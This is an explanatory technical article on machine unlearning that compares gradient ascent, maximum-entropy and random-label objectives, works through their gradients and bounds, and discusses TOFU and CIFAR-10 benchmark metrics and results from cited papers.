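# Maximum-entropy and random-label unlearning: how they work and how they damage models

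## What unlearning is meant to achieve and how it is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data, or of a chosen body of knowledge, from a trained model. The model may be an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, or a large language model, which writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training spreads the effect of each example across millions or billions of parameters, so the model contains no separate record to delete, and deleting the original file does not change the parameters.

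Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give several reasons for work on unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to demand deletion of their data, and a language model can repeat a social security number from its training data. Models can also reproduce passages from copyrighted novels, or help someone past a bottleneck in making a biological weapon. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, add two more reasons. Some data is illegal to possess, such as the child abuse images found in a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Training data can also be poisoned, which means an attacker corrupts it to plant a hidden flaw in the model.

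The most direct way to make a model forget data is to train a new one from scratch without that data. This works by construction, but it is slow. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, 2026) used 182 passes through the data to retrain even a small image classifier, while the standard unlearning methods it compared ran for ten or fewer. Most people can't afford to retrain a large language model. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the training corpus is so large that nobody can reliably find every passage about a given person to leave out. Practical unlearning therefore means altering the existing model, usually through brief further training, and then checking what else changed.

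The *forget set* is the training examples, or the texts on a topic, whose influence unlearning should remove. The *retain set* is the data on which the model should keep its performance, and the *neighbour set* is the part of the retain set that most resembles the forget set. If the forget set is twenty questions about one novelist, questions about another novelist are neighbours, but questions about the boiling point of water are not. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch without the forget set and is the usual standard of comparison. *Utility* is performance on everything the model was not meant to forget. *Model integrity* is freedom from wrong associations, unreliable answers and other side effects of unlearning. A model can lose some integrity even if it keeps most of its average accuracy.

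### Three aims that come apart

Researchers who want a model to forget may have different goals. They may want it to match a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, to withhold certain knowledge, or to make uninformative predictions.

Brimhall and colleagues give the strictest version of the matching aim, which is that nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the forget set. They illustrate it with k-nearest-neighbours classification, which stores every training example and labels a new one by the stored examples closest to it. Deleting an example from the store produces a model identical to one that never had it, but neural networks don't allow this kind of direct deletion.

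Withholding requires only that the model not disclose the knowledge, regardless of what a retrained model would have done, so a refusal such as "I don't know" is enough. This is often closer to what people want for hazardous knowledge. A stricter version requires that the knowledge not return. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK* that a low score on the forget set is poor evidence of forgetting if small changes to the model's weights restore the knowledge.

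Under the uninformative aim, the model should respond to the forget set as if the model were guessing. Yuan and colleagues adopt this aim for language models. They use a randomly initialised network as the standard because it has learned nothing, and they treat it as spreading its probability evenly over the vocabulary.

These aims can be far apart. Khosrowshahli and colleagues retrained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after removing a random 10% of the training images (4,500 images). The retrained model classified 94.32% of the removed images correctly, the same as its accuracy on ordinary test images. This is expected, because the removed images are new to the retrained model, and it can still recognise a new picture of a cat after learning from the thousands of cat pictures that remained.

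A model that gives uniform predictions on those 4,500 images would be right about one time in ten, and a model that reliably gave wrong labels would never be right. Both would have "forgotten" much more than a retrained model, and anyone with the removed images could easily tell either of them from the retrained one.

The gap depends on what is in the forget set. If the researchers had removed every picture of a cat, the retrained model would not have learned to answer "cat", and zero accuracy on cats would have been correct. Wrong or uniform outputs differ so much from the retrained model's when the forget set consists of scattered examples, as it does when individual people ask for deletion.

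The retrained standard is awkward for language models because a model that never saw the data may invent answers about it. Yuan and colleagues asked a model about a set of invented authors who had been left out of its fine-tuning. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they classed 74% of its answers as hallucinations, meaning direct replies that contradicted the reference answer. One author's father was a civil engineer and her mother was unemployed, but the model said they were a makeup artist and a research scientist. Yuan and colleagues take this as a reason to give up the retrained model as a target, since a person who has asked for erasure may not welcome an invented biography. That objection is reasonable, but a model that fails to answer only the questions about one person also behaves unlike any model that never saw data about that person.

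### Scores for image classifiers

Three of the usual measures are accuracy on the forget set, on the retain set, and on test images not used in training. (Khosrowshahli and colleagues report the first as "unlearning accuracy", which, despite its name, is the error rate on the forget set.) The fourth is membership inference, a test in which an attacker tries to tell from the model's response to an example whether that example was in the training data. For all four, the target is the retrained model's score.

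| Measure | Retrained without a random 10% | Retrained without a random 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 94.32% | 80.46% |
| Retain accuracy | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Test accuracy | 94.32% | 79.74% |
| Membership-inference score | 13.13 | 20.09 |

These figures come from Khosrowshahli and colleagues, with forget accuracy computed from their error rate. They compare methods by averaging the distances between the unlearned and retrained models on the four measures. Plain fine-tuning, which only continues training on the retain set, had distances of 5.06, 2.44, 2.47 and 23.79 points at 10%, for an *average gap* of 8.44.

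The average gap ignores whether a method scores above or below the retrained model. At 50%, fine-tuning had a mean test accuracy of 91.71%, well above the retrained model's 79.74%, and the difference of about 12 points counted against it even though its accuracy was better. A large gap is therefore not in itself evidence of damage. Its meaning depends on which of the four measures produced it and whether the method scored above or below the retrained model.

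A popular older score, described by Brimhall and colleagues, can mislead in the opposite way. It rewards a large difference between retain accuracy and forget accuracy, on the intuition that the model has kept what it learned from the retain data and lost what it learned from the forget data. On the random 10% of CIFAR-10, the retrained model shows a difference of only 5.68 points, so a method that pushes the difference much higher scores better while moving away from the retrained model.

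### TOFU and the scores for language models

The most common test for language models is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all. Because the authors do not exist, no model can have learned about them before, and the experimenters know exactly where the knowledge came from. They fine-tune a language model on all 200 authors and then ask an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). Making a stand-in for the retrained model takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the remaining authors.

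The fine-tuning teaches the model about the authors. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, it raised the ROUGE score on these questions from 0.36 to 0.98. ROUGE measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer, on a scale from zero to one.

After unlearning, TOFU measures the model's utility on three sets of questions, each further from the forget set than the last. The first covers the other invented authors. TOFU calls this the retain set, though Yuan and colleagues rightly observe that it is really a neighbour set. The second covers real authors, and the third covers general facts about the world. These last two sets have only 100 and 117 questions, according to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025).

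Maini and colleagues take three measurements on each of these sets. Two are ROUGE and the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The other is the *truth ratio*, which compares false answers with true ones:

truth ratio = (average probability of several false answers) ÷ (probability of a paraphrase of the true answer)

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A low ratio means that the model prefers the truth, so for utility they use one minus the ratio, with a floor at zero. That makes nine numbers, and *model utility* is their harmonic mean:

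H = n ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

As any one x approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit, so H also approaches zero, however good the other scores are. Maini and colleagues intended this, so that a single very low score would not be hidden by averaging.

A result from Yuan and colleagues shows the effect. They add three measurements of their own (repetitive output, change of meaning compared with the model before unlearning, and factual agreement with the reference), which makes eighteen numbers over the three sets. After forgetting 5% of the authors, one method had a model utility of 0.0000, although only two of the eighteen numbers were exactly zero (ROUGE and factual agreement on real authors). Several others were close to zero, but ROUGE on world facts was still 0.41, and the ordinary average of all eighteen was about 0.23. A utility of zero therefore means that the model failed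 completely on at least one measurement, but not necessarily on all of them. Nor does it mean that the model produced gibberish, because a model that replies "I don't know" to every question about real authors also scores zero.

Two scores are commonly used to measure forgetting, and they reflect different aims. *Forget quality*, from Maini and colleagues, compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. The score is the test's p-value. Below the conventional 0.05, the two models are plainly different; a high value means that the test cannot separate them. *Forget efficacy*, from Yuan and colleagues, is one minus the average of five measurements of how well the model still does on the forget set. It rewards distance from the true answers and does not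 use the retrained model for comparison. Their retrained model's invented answers had a ROUGE overlap of 0.41 with the true ones, so a perfect imitation of that model would pass on forget quality but score below the maximum on forget efficacy.

Both scores are open to dispute. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* argues that forget quality is highly sensitive to the choice of reference answers. Figures also can't be safely compared across papers. "Model utility" in *TULIP* (2026) is an average of ROUGE scores, which doesn't automatically fall to zero when one of them does. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports each method at the settings that maximise the harmonic mean of utility and forget quality, which excludes runs where utility collapsed.

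### Gradient ascent and its collapse

The simplest way to unlearn is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers a loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

L = average of log p over the forget set.

The hope is that undoing the optimisation on those examples will lead back to a model that never saw them.

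The problem is that log p has no lower bound. Each thousandfold cut in p lowers it by about 6.9, whether p falls from 1 to 0.001 or from one in a million to one in a billion, so the method's objective keeps improving long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show the consequence in a simple linear classifier, where the gradient on an example with input x is (1 − p) times x. In normal training, p rises towards one, so 1 − p shrinks and learning slows down. In gradient ascent, p falls towards zero and 1 − p rises towards one, so the updates are largest on examples the model has already forgotten. The parameters keep changing at a steady pace, which also alters the model's other behaviour because it depends on the same parameters.

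Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result *catastrophic collapse*. When they used gradient ascent alone to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality rose briefly, then fell, because a badly damaged model does not resemble the retrained one either.

Retain data helps, but not reliably. Gradient difference, the usual fix, raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. When Maini and colleagues tried it on Llama-2-7B with a 5% forget set, the damage was greater on material more similar to that set. ROUGE fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. Even with retain data, some of their models produced gibberish after two passes through the forget set, including one that began a sensible sentence about an author's series of books and ended it with "running running running".

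Results depend a good deal on the size of the forget set. At 1%, Maini and colleagues saw Llama's utility hold steady, but forget quality never rose above 0.01. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), which used a different training set-up, found 1% fairly easy, but at 5% and 10% both gradient ascent and gradient difference quickly reduced utility. A larger forget set does not always reduce utility more. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, gradient difference ended with a utility of 0.67 at 1%, 0.00 at 5% and 0.56 at 10%, because at 10% the model partly recovered before training stopped.

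Results also depend on the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, Khosrowshahli and colleagues report a mean retain accuracy of 88.73% for gradient ascent when forgetting 10% of the images and 44.28% when forgetting half. The second figure averages over five learning rates, with a standard deviation of 51 points, which suggests that some runs left the classifier nearly intact and others reduced it to guessing. A careful engineer would have discarded the worst runs, but a method this sensitive to the learning rate is hard to trust.

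Zhang, Lin and colleagues responded by slowing gradient ascent with a loss whose gradient shrinks once an example is unlearned. Two other families of methods don't use ascent. Maximum-entropy unlearning trains the model to give near-uniform output probabilities on the forget set. The model can reach this target, at which point training can stop. Random-label unlearning keeps the ordinary training loss but pairs the forget inputs with arbitrary labels or answers.

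## The maximum-entropy objective

Maximum-entropy unlearning trains a model to predict a uniform distribution in place of the answer it should forget. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from the answer but doesn't specify what it should predict instead.

### One training step

Take a classifier with K = 10 classes and a photograph of a cat from the forget set. The network turns the photograph into ten raw scores, the logits z₁ to z₁₀, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

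pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

A loss then measures how far p is from the uniform distribution U, which gives each class a probability of 1/K, here 0.1. Backpropagation computes how a small change to each parameter would change the loss, and the optimiser adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. This lowers the score for "cat" and raises the other nine scores. The calculation doesn't use the true label, whereas gradient ascent requires it and random-label unlearning requires a substitute for it.

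An update that flattens the output for one cat can flatten it for other cats too, so most methods add the ordinary training loss on some retain examples to the same step:

L = α × (distance from uniform on the forget examples) + (average of −log p(correct answer) on the retain examples)

The weight α sets how strongly the method promotes forgetting. On TOFU, Yuan and colleagues found that forgetting improved as α rose to 0.1 and then levelled off. Utility hardly changed with α, except for a slight loss at high values with the smallest forget set.

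The usual distance is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the uniform one:

KL(p‖U) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ (1/K))

= Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + log K × Σ pᵢ

= log K − H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, and the last line uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one. Since log K is a constant, lowering this divergence and raising the entropy are the same operation.

The loss lies between zero and log K. It is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it equals zero only when p is uniform. It cannot exceed log K because each entropy term −pᵢ log pᵢ is zero or positive, so the entropy is never negative. In natural logarithms, log K is 2.30 for ten classes and about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

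Khosrowshahli and colleagues argue that these bounds make training stable. But the bounds apply only to the loss, so they do not limit how far the parameters move as the output becomes uniform, or what else changes in the process.

### Two losses with the same minimum

Another loss also goes by the name of entropy maximisation. It is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the correct label replaced by uniform targets:

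−(1/K) × Σ log pᵢ = log K + KL(U‖p)

Here the uniform distribution is the first argument of the divergence. This loss is also lowest when p is uniform, where it equals log K rather than zero. It grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, but this does no harm because training minimizes the loss, unlike gradient ascent, which maximizes an unbounded one.

The two losses differ in how strongly they act on a model that is still confident. The gradient with respect to each logit shows this. Changing logit zᵢ changes every probability, because the softmax makes them share a total of one: the derivative of pⱼ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when j = i and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. Applying the chain rule to each loss gives

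entropy loss, KL(p‖U): gradient on zᵢ = pᵢ(log pᵢ + H)

uniform cross-entropy: gradient on zᵢ = pᵢ − 1/K

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01. The entropy is 0.50, so the gradient of the entropy loss with respect to the "cat" logit is 0.91 × (−0.094 + 0.500) = 0.37. The gradient of uniform cross-entropy is 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81. If the probabilities are instead 0.9991 for "cat" and 0.0001 for each other class, the entropy gradient falls to 0.008 and the cross-entropy gradient rises to 0.90.

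| Probability of the top class | Entropy loss (ceiling 2.30) | Gradient of the entropy loss on the top logit | Gradient of uniform cross-entropy on the top logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.91 | 1.80 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 0.9991 | 2.29 | 0.008 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the entropy loss is close to its maximum, but its gradient is almost zero. As the model becomes certain, log p for the top class and the entropy H both approach zero, and so does the gradient. Gradient descent directly on the ten logits, with a step size of one, would take eight steps to lower the top probability from 0.9991 to below 0.5 with uniform cross-entropy, and about 130 with the entropy loss.

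The entropy loss has a weak gradient only when predictions are confident. With ten classes and the remaining probability split evenly among the other nine, its gradient is larger than that of uniform cross-entropy whenever the top probability is between 0.10 and about 0.73. A confident prediction can therefore barely change for a long time and then flatten quickly.

This matters because models are most confident on memorised data. Garber and Tirer (2026) prove a general version of the result in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*. They study masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. If a model gives its memorised token a probability of 1 − ε, the gradient of KL(model‖target) is at most a constant times ε log(V/ε), where V is the vocabulary size, so it vanishes as ε approaches zero. The gradient of KL(target‖model)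 does not vanish unless the target is also certain of the same token.

They then measured the effect on LLaDA-8B, a model of this type that they had fine-tuned on TOFU. Before unlearning, the model gave the memorised token a probability above 0.99 at 77.2% of the 7,211 positions they checked. With KL(model‖target), this share fell to 75.0% after one pass through the forget set and 18.8% after nine. With KL(target‖model), it fell to 26.1% after one pass and 0.9% after nine.

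The target in that experiment was the original model's prediction with the question hidden, not a uniform distribution, so the numbers support the mechanism but don't measure it for maximum-entropy unlearning itself. A weak gradient alone should only delay forgetting, but progress under KL(model‖target) stopped after about six passes, well short of the forgetting achieved with the other loss. Garber and Tirer attribute this to the irregular shape of the loss in a real network.

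They do give an example with a uniform target. When asked where an invented author was born, the unlearned model produced a garbled sentence that still contained the correct answer, "Seoul, South Korea".

The arithmetic and this experiment don't show that the entropy loss always fails on confident models. Most language-model experiments use an optimiser such as AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size, so a gradient that is small everywhere can still produce a normal step. The problem arises when some gradients are much smaller than others, because the retain examples and the less firmly memorised tokens then determine how the parameters change.

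Yuan and colleagues trained with AdamW and reported a model's replies after each pass through a 10% forget set. After the first pass, the model repeated the memorised answer about an author's parents word for word. After the second, it produced fragments of words in several languages. A slow start followed by a rapid fall would produce this pattern, although the learning rate was also still warming up during the first pass.

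The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Khosrowshahli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier towards uniform outputs on a random 10% of its training images, while also training it on retain data. The classifier still labelled about 99% of that 10% correctly, compared with 94% for the retrained model. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so the forget loss may have hardly changed the outputs, or it may have made them nearly uniform with the correct class still slightly ahead.

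Papers do not always make clear which loss they use. Yuan and colleagues write KL(p‖U), as do Khosrowshahli and colleagues and *WSS-CL* (2025), a method for image classifiers. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) describes uniform cross-entropy as maximising entropy. *PURGE* (2026) writes a divergence with the logarithm of the model's output first and the uniform distribution second. The divergence function in PyTorch, the standard programming library, takes its inputs in that order but computes the divergence the other way round. Anyone who copies the formula into code may therefore train with KL(U‖p), and for a confident model the direction of the divergence can determine whether training has any effect.

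Near the uniform distribution, the choice stops mattering. With ten classes and a top probability of 0.11, both gradients on the top logit are about 0.01. Entesari and colleagues argue that gradients this small slow the last stage of training, so they flatten the logits directly. *BLADE* (2026) raises nearly the opposite objection, that the small nonzero gradients on almost-flat tokens keep disturbing the model for no benefit, so it switches the loss off once the entropy is high enough. Both points are accurate, and which one matters more depends on how flat the outputs need to be.

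### Why anyone would want uniform outputs

The usual argument equates forgetting with uncertainty. *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* (2025), which deals with models trained jointly by organisations that hold different information about the same people, argues that a model that has truly forgotten an example should be unable to tell the classes apart. By that standard, a confident wrong answer does not count as forgetting. The method's loss rewards entropy and also penalises KL(p‖U). By the identity above, these are equivalent, so the second term changes only the weight. *WSS-CL* similarly argues that a uniform output removes any leaning towards a particular class.

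For image classifiers, the argument for maximum entropy is weak when the forget set is a random sample, because the retrained model still classified most of the removed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The argument is stronger when a model should forget a whole class, or a fact that can't be inferred from anything else.

Yuan and colleagues argue for the maximum-entropy objective on grounds specific to language models. A retrained classifier must choose one of a few labels, and researchers can compare its accuracy with that of the unlearned model. A retrained language model can write anything, so nobody can say in advance how it would reply to a question about a person it has never encountered. Yuan and colleagues therefore replace the retrained model with a randomly initialised one, whose behaviour is easy to specify because it guesses at random among all tokens.

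The uniform distribution is a clear target, but it represents ignorance of everything rather than ignorance of one author. Someone who has never heard of a novelist can still form a sentence about her. The uniform distribution gives a fragment of Cyrillic the same probability as "the", so training a model to match it removes grammar along with the facts, at least in the contexts where training succeeds.

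*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares a language model's predictions about real facts it has memorised with its predictions about made-up facts, which it cannot have learned. The predictions about made-up facts have substantially higher entropy. The paper concludes that raising entropy can replace comparison with a retrained model, which is useful when no retrained model exists. These measurements support raising entropy more than they support maximising it. The entropy for made-up facts may still be far below the maximum, and the comparison gives no evidence that a model makes uniform predictions about facts it doesn't know.

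Some methods try to choose a more realistic target than the uniform distribution. *PURGE* can use the original model's average output over the retain set, and Khosrowshahli and colleagues have a version that averages over separate held-out data. However, if the classes are equally common and the classifier is accurate, the average gives each class a probability of about 1/K, so the target is nearly uniform again. The retain-set average differs from uniform when the classes are unbalanced, or when the forget set is an entire class, because the average then gives that class almost no probability.

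### The loss for a language model

For a language model, the K outcomes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it makes a new prediction at every position in the text. Yuan and colleagues join each forget question to its answer, making one sequence of T tokens. At each position t, the model receives the true tokens up to that point and produces a distribution Pₜ for the next one. The forget loss for the sequence is

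(1/T) × Σₜ KL(Pₜ‖U)

and training averages this over the forget set. To this they add the ordinary next-token loss on retain examples, as in the single-step formula above. With that retain term, the model's utility stayed between 0.73 and 0.75 for all three sizes of TOFU forget set. The method is now a common point of comparison, and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) lists it among the existing forget losses.

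The loss averages over all token positions with equal weight. In "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", only the name is private, but the loss also trains the model toward a uniform prediction where the next token is "full" or "is". The model has to learn this while still predicting the same words confidently in sentences about other authors, and only the retain term trains it to do that.

Most earlier work applied the forget loss only to the answer. Yuan and colleagues also apply it to the question tokens, and they justify this with an experiment on all three TOFU tasks in which leaving the questions out made performance on the retain set less stable. This is a little surprising because questions about different authors share much of their wording, so one might expect applying the forget loss to that wording to damage the retained questions more.

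When a model's prediction is flat, the text it produces depends on how the software picks tokens. Sampling from a uniform distribution produces random fragments. If the software always picks the most probable token, a tiny difference in probability determines the choice, and it may pick the same token every time. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model with random weights answers a question about book titles by repeating the Portuguese word "depois", and their unlearned model answers the same question by repeating a single Cyrillic letter.

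The output stops making sense well before the distribution is fully uniform. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) also trains a language model towards uniform predictions, and classes an input as forgotten based on the average entropy of the model's predictions. The paper's formula uses KL(p‖U) and the logarithm of the vocabulary size K, but it reduces to entropy because KL(p‖U) = log K − H(p). The cut-off is 5.0, which in natural logarithms is the entropy of an even choice among about 148 tokens, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. The responses classed as forgotten are almost always gibberish. That may be acceptable for dangerous requests, but a person who asks about a forgotten author gets a reply that looks like a malfunction.

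### An untrained network as the teacher

The idea of imitating an untrained model predates its use for language models. In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023) trained a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of two "teacher" networks. The competent teacher is the original trained model, and the incompetent teacher is an untrained network with random weights. The student starts as a copy of the original and learns to match the competent teacher on retain examples and the incompetent one on forget examples. On retain examples, it therefore learns from the original model's full output, not just the correct labels.

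The paper's experiments cover removing random subsets and whole classes. Chundawat and colleagues also propose a score for forgetting, *zero retrain forgetting*, that does not require a retrained model. This saves compute when the score is used after deployment, but it also means that a good score is no evidence that the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one.

The incompetent teacher is a randomly initialised network, and its outputs are a noisy version of the uniform target. Random initialisation doesn't systematically favour any class, so averaged over many such networks, each class would get a probability of 1/K. A single network's random weights give some classes slightly higher scores than others, and the pattern can vary between inputs. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would copy these random differences.

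Teacher-student training normally minimises KL(q‖p), where q is the teacher's output for a forget example and p is the student's. The gradient on logit i is then pᵢ − qᵢ. When q is close to uniform, this is almost the gradient of uniform cross-entropy, so it stays large even when the student is confident. Training with an incompetent teacher and this loss can therefore start to unlearn a firmly memorised example, which minimising KL(p‖U) has difficulty doing, even though the two methods have nearly the same goal.

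*RULER* (2026) tests a later version for tabular data that keeps the frozen random teacher for the forget set but has no competent teacher. The original model only initializes the student, and training on the true labels preserves performance on the retain set. The method is therefore very similar to maximum-entropy unlearning with a standard retain loss.

### Entropy maximisation in image generators

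An image generator has no short list of classes to spread its probability over, so the objective needs a different form. *Unleashing Uncertainty* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for diffusion models, called SAFEMax. Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to pictures in T stages, until only noise remains. A network learns to predict the noise in a partly corrupted picture, given the picture's class and the stage t. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise the network predicts.

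SAFEMax trains the network to make the wrong prediction for one class. Its forget loss is the average of

ψ(t) × ‖ε_T − ε(x_t, c, t)‖²

where x_t is the picture at stage t, c is the class to forget, ε(x_t, c, t) is the network's prediction, and ε_T is the noise of the final stage, when nothing of the picture is left. Whatever stage the picture has reached, the network learns to respond as if it were at the last one. Removing noise then no longer uncovers a picture, and a request for the forgotten class yields noise. For the other classes, training continues as normal.

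The factor ψ(t) = exp(−λt/T) weights the forget loss according to how noisy the picture is. With λ = 1, it falls from 1 for nearly clean pictures to 0.37 for pure noise. Lightly corrupted pictures still show their class, but heavily corrupted ones look much the same whatever their class, so changing how the model handles them is more likely to affect the classes it should keep. In a test that removed the airplane class from a CIFAR-10 model, this weighting improved the quality of the remaining classes by 5.62%, measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard comparison between generated and real images. Raising λ further caused some airplanes to reappear.

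Spartalis and colleagues support the method with Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. It puts a lower limit on the chance of failing to reconstruct an original picture x from a generated picture x̂:

probability of error ≥ (H(x|x̂) − 1) ÷ log(number of possible pictures)

Here H(x|x̂) is the uncertainty that remains about the original image after seeing the generated one. The more the output resembles pure noise, the higher this uncertainty and the minimum error. This reasonably explains why the forgotten class disappears, but not whether the other nine survive. The evidence for their survival is experimental: SAFEMax's average quality score for the retained classes was 16.74, nearly the same as the 16.76 of a rival method, SalUn. SAFEMax took about six minutes per class, and SalUn took about twelve.

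To test the forgetting, the researchers removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn, asked the model for pictures of it, and gave the results to a separate classifier. The classifier never recognised the forgotten class for nine of the ten classes, but when the class was birds, it labelled the noise as birds every time. Its predictions were not uniform even though SAFEMax's outputs were pure noise. Their average entropy was between 1.12 and 1.16, about half the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes if the figures use natural logarithms.

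## The random-label objective

Random-label unlearning trains the network on examples from the forget set with randomly drawn labels. A photograph of a cat might be labelled "truck", and the optimiser then adjusts the network to make "truck" more likely for that photograph. Relabelling takes almost no computation. What the network learns depends on how the engineer draws the labels.

### From baseline to method

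In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) used random labels as a baseline for their own method, which aimed to remove information from the weights themselves. They also compared it with other simple alternatives, such as raising the loss on the forget set or deleting the forgotten class from the network's last layer. For the random-label baseline, they resampled the labels of the forget images and fine-tuned the network on the whole training set. They called this an incorrect way to forget because the network's outputs on the forget images looked quite unlike those of a retrained model.

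Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) proposed random relabelling as an unlearning method in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, where they call it simply "Unlearning". The paper's similarly named "Amnesiac Unlearning" is a different method, which stores the parameter updates from the original training run and later subtracts the ones from batches that contained forget data. To remove a whole class by relabelling, they give every example in it a randomly chosen wrong label. To remove scattered examples, they replace each one with a few copies that have random wrong labels. They then train the network for a few passes on the altered dataset, which still includes the retain data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the network could recognise almost none of the target images after five passes. The owner has to keep the sensitive data until this training ends, which Graves and colleagues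 think acceptable because European law allows up to a month for deletion.

Li and Ghosh (2023), in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, handle deletion requests one at a time and without any retain data. With K classes, they make K − 1 copies of each deleted image, each with a different wrong label, and feed them to the network as a single batch, though their introduction also allows a random selection of the wrong labels. The computation per request therefore doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Because errors build up over many requests, they suggest retraining from scratch after a fixed number, for example 600 (1% of the training images) on the MNIST set of handwritten digits.

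In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) test another version without retain data, which fine-tunes the network on the relabelled forget set alone. They credit this version to Hayase, Yasutomi and Katoh (2020).

All of these methods minimise the average of −log p(drawn label) on the forget examples, and those that use retain data add the usual retain term. An engineer has to decide whether to draw each label once or redraw it on every pass, and whether the true label can be drawn.

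### Why fresh labels lead to uniform outputs

Suppose the program draws a new label y each time a forget example comes up, and all K labels are equally likely, including the true one. The network's current output p cannot depend on a label that the program has only just drawn, so the expected loss on the example is

E[−log p_y] = Σ (1/K) × (−log pᵢ) = −(1/K) × Σ log pᵢ

This is the uniform cross-entropy loss from the previous section, so the two families of methods share a minimum.

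The gradients also match on average. For a drawn label y, the gradient with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y is the one-hot vector with a one in position y and zeros elsewhere. The average of e_y over the draws is the uniform distribution U, so the average gradient is p − U. Backpropagation multiplies the logit gradient by a matrix that doesn't depend on the label, so the average gradients also match for every parameter in the network.

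In expectation, a step of plain gradient descent on random labels is the same as a step of maximum-entropy unlearning with uniform cross-entropy. With an optimiser such as Adam, the match is only approximate, because noisy gradients raise its running estimate of gradient size and so shorten its steps. The average gradient from random labels stays large on confident predictions, unlike that of the entropy loss KL(p‖U), which is weak there. If a ten-class network assigns nearly all its probability to "cat", nine of the ten possible labels give a gradient close to 1 on the "cat" logit, and the "cat" label gives a gradient close to 0.

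The results of Golatkar and colleagues fit this account. When they relabelled a whole class, the network misclassified 88.1% of the forgotten images on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on a set of ten celebrities' faces, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The error rate alone is weak evidence, because a network that had memorised one random label per image would also be wrong about 90% of the time. But that network would make confident predictions, whereas the entropy of the actual predictions on forgotten images was close to that of a random guess. Chen and colleagues found similar results without retain data. Their network classified 10.4% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class correctly, with far higher entropy than the retrained model.

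The proof concerns only the minimum of the forget term, and training may stop well before reaching it. When Golatkar and colleagues relabelled just 100 images from one CIFAR-10 class, the network still classified all 100 correctly, while the retrained model got 19.3% of them wrong. The random labels had little effect because thousands of other images of the same class kept their true label.

Without retain data, the opposite problem can occur because nothing in the fresh-label loss protects the other classes. A network that ignores its input and gives every image a uniform output reaches the minimum of that loss exactly. The network can stay close to the original only if training takes few, small steps.

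### Noise that does not fade

With uniform cross-entropy, the gradient on a forget example's logits is zero once its output is uniform, and the example stops changing the network. With random labels, it never stops. The squared length of one sampled gradient is

‖p − e_y‖² = Σ pᵢ² − 2p_y + 1

If every pᵢ is 1/K, this becomes 1/K − 2/K + 1 = 1 − 1/K. For ten classes, the gradient is −0.9 on the drawn label's logit and 0.1 on each of the other nine, and the squares of these values sum to 0.9.

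The noise is just as large earlier in training. Averaging over the draws for any p gives

E‖p − e_y‖² = ‖p − U‖² + (1 − 1/K)

The first term is the squared length of the gradient of cross-entropy with uniform targets, which moves the output toward uniform. The second comes from the random draw of the label and does not depend on p. When a ten-class network is almost certain of "cat", both terms are about 0.9. As the output approaches uniform, the first term falls to zero, leaving only the 0.9 from the random draw.

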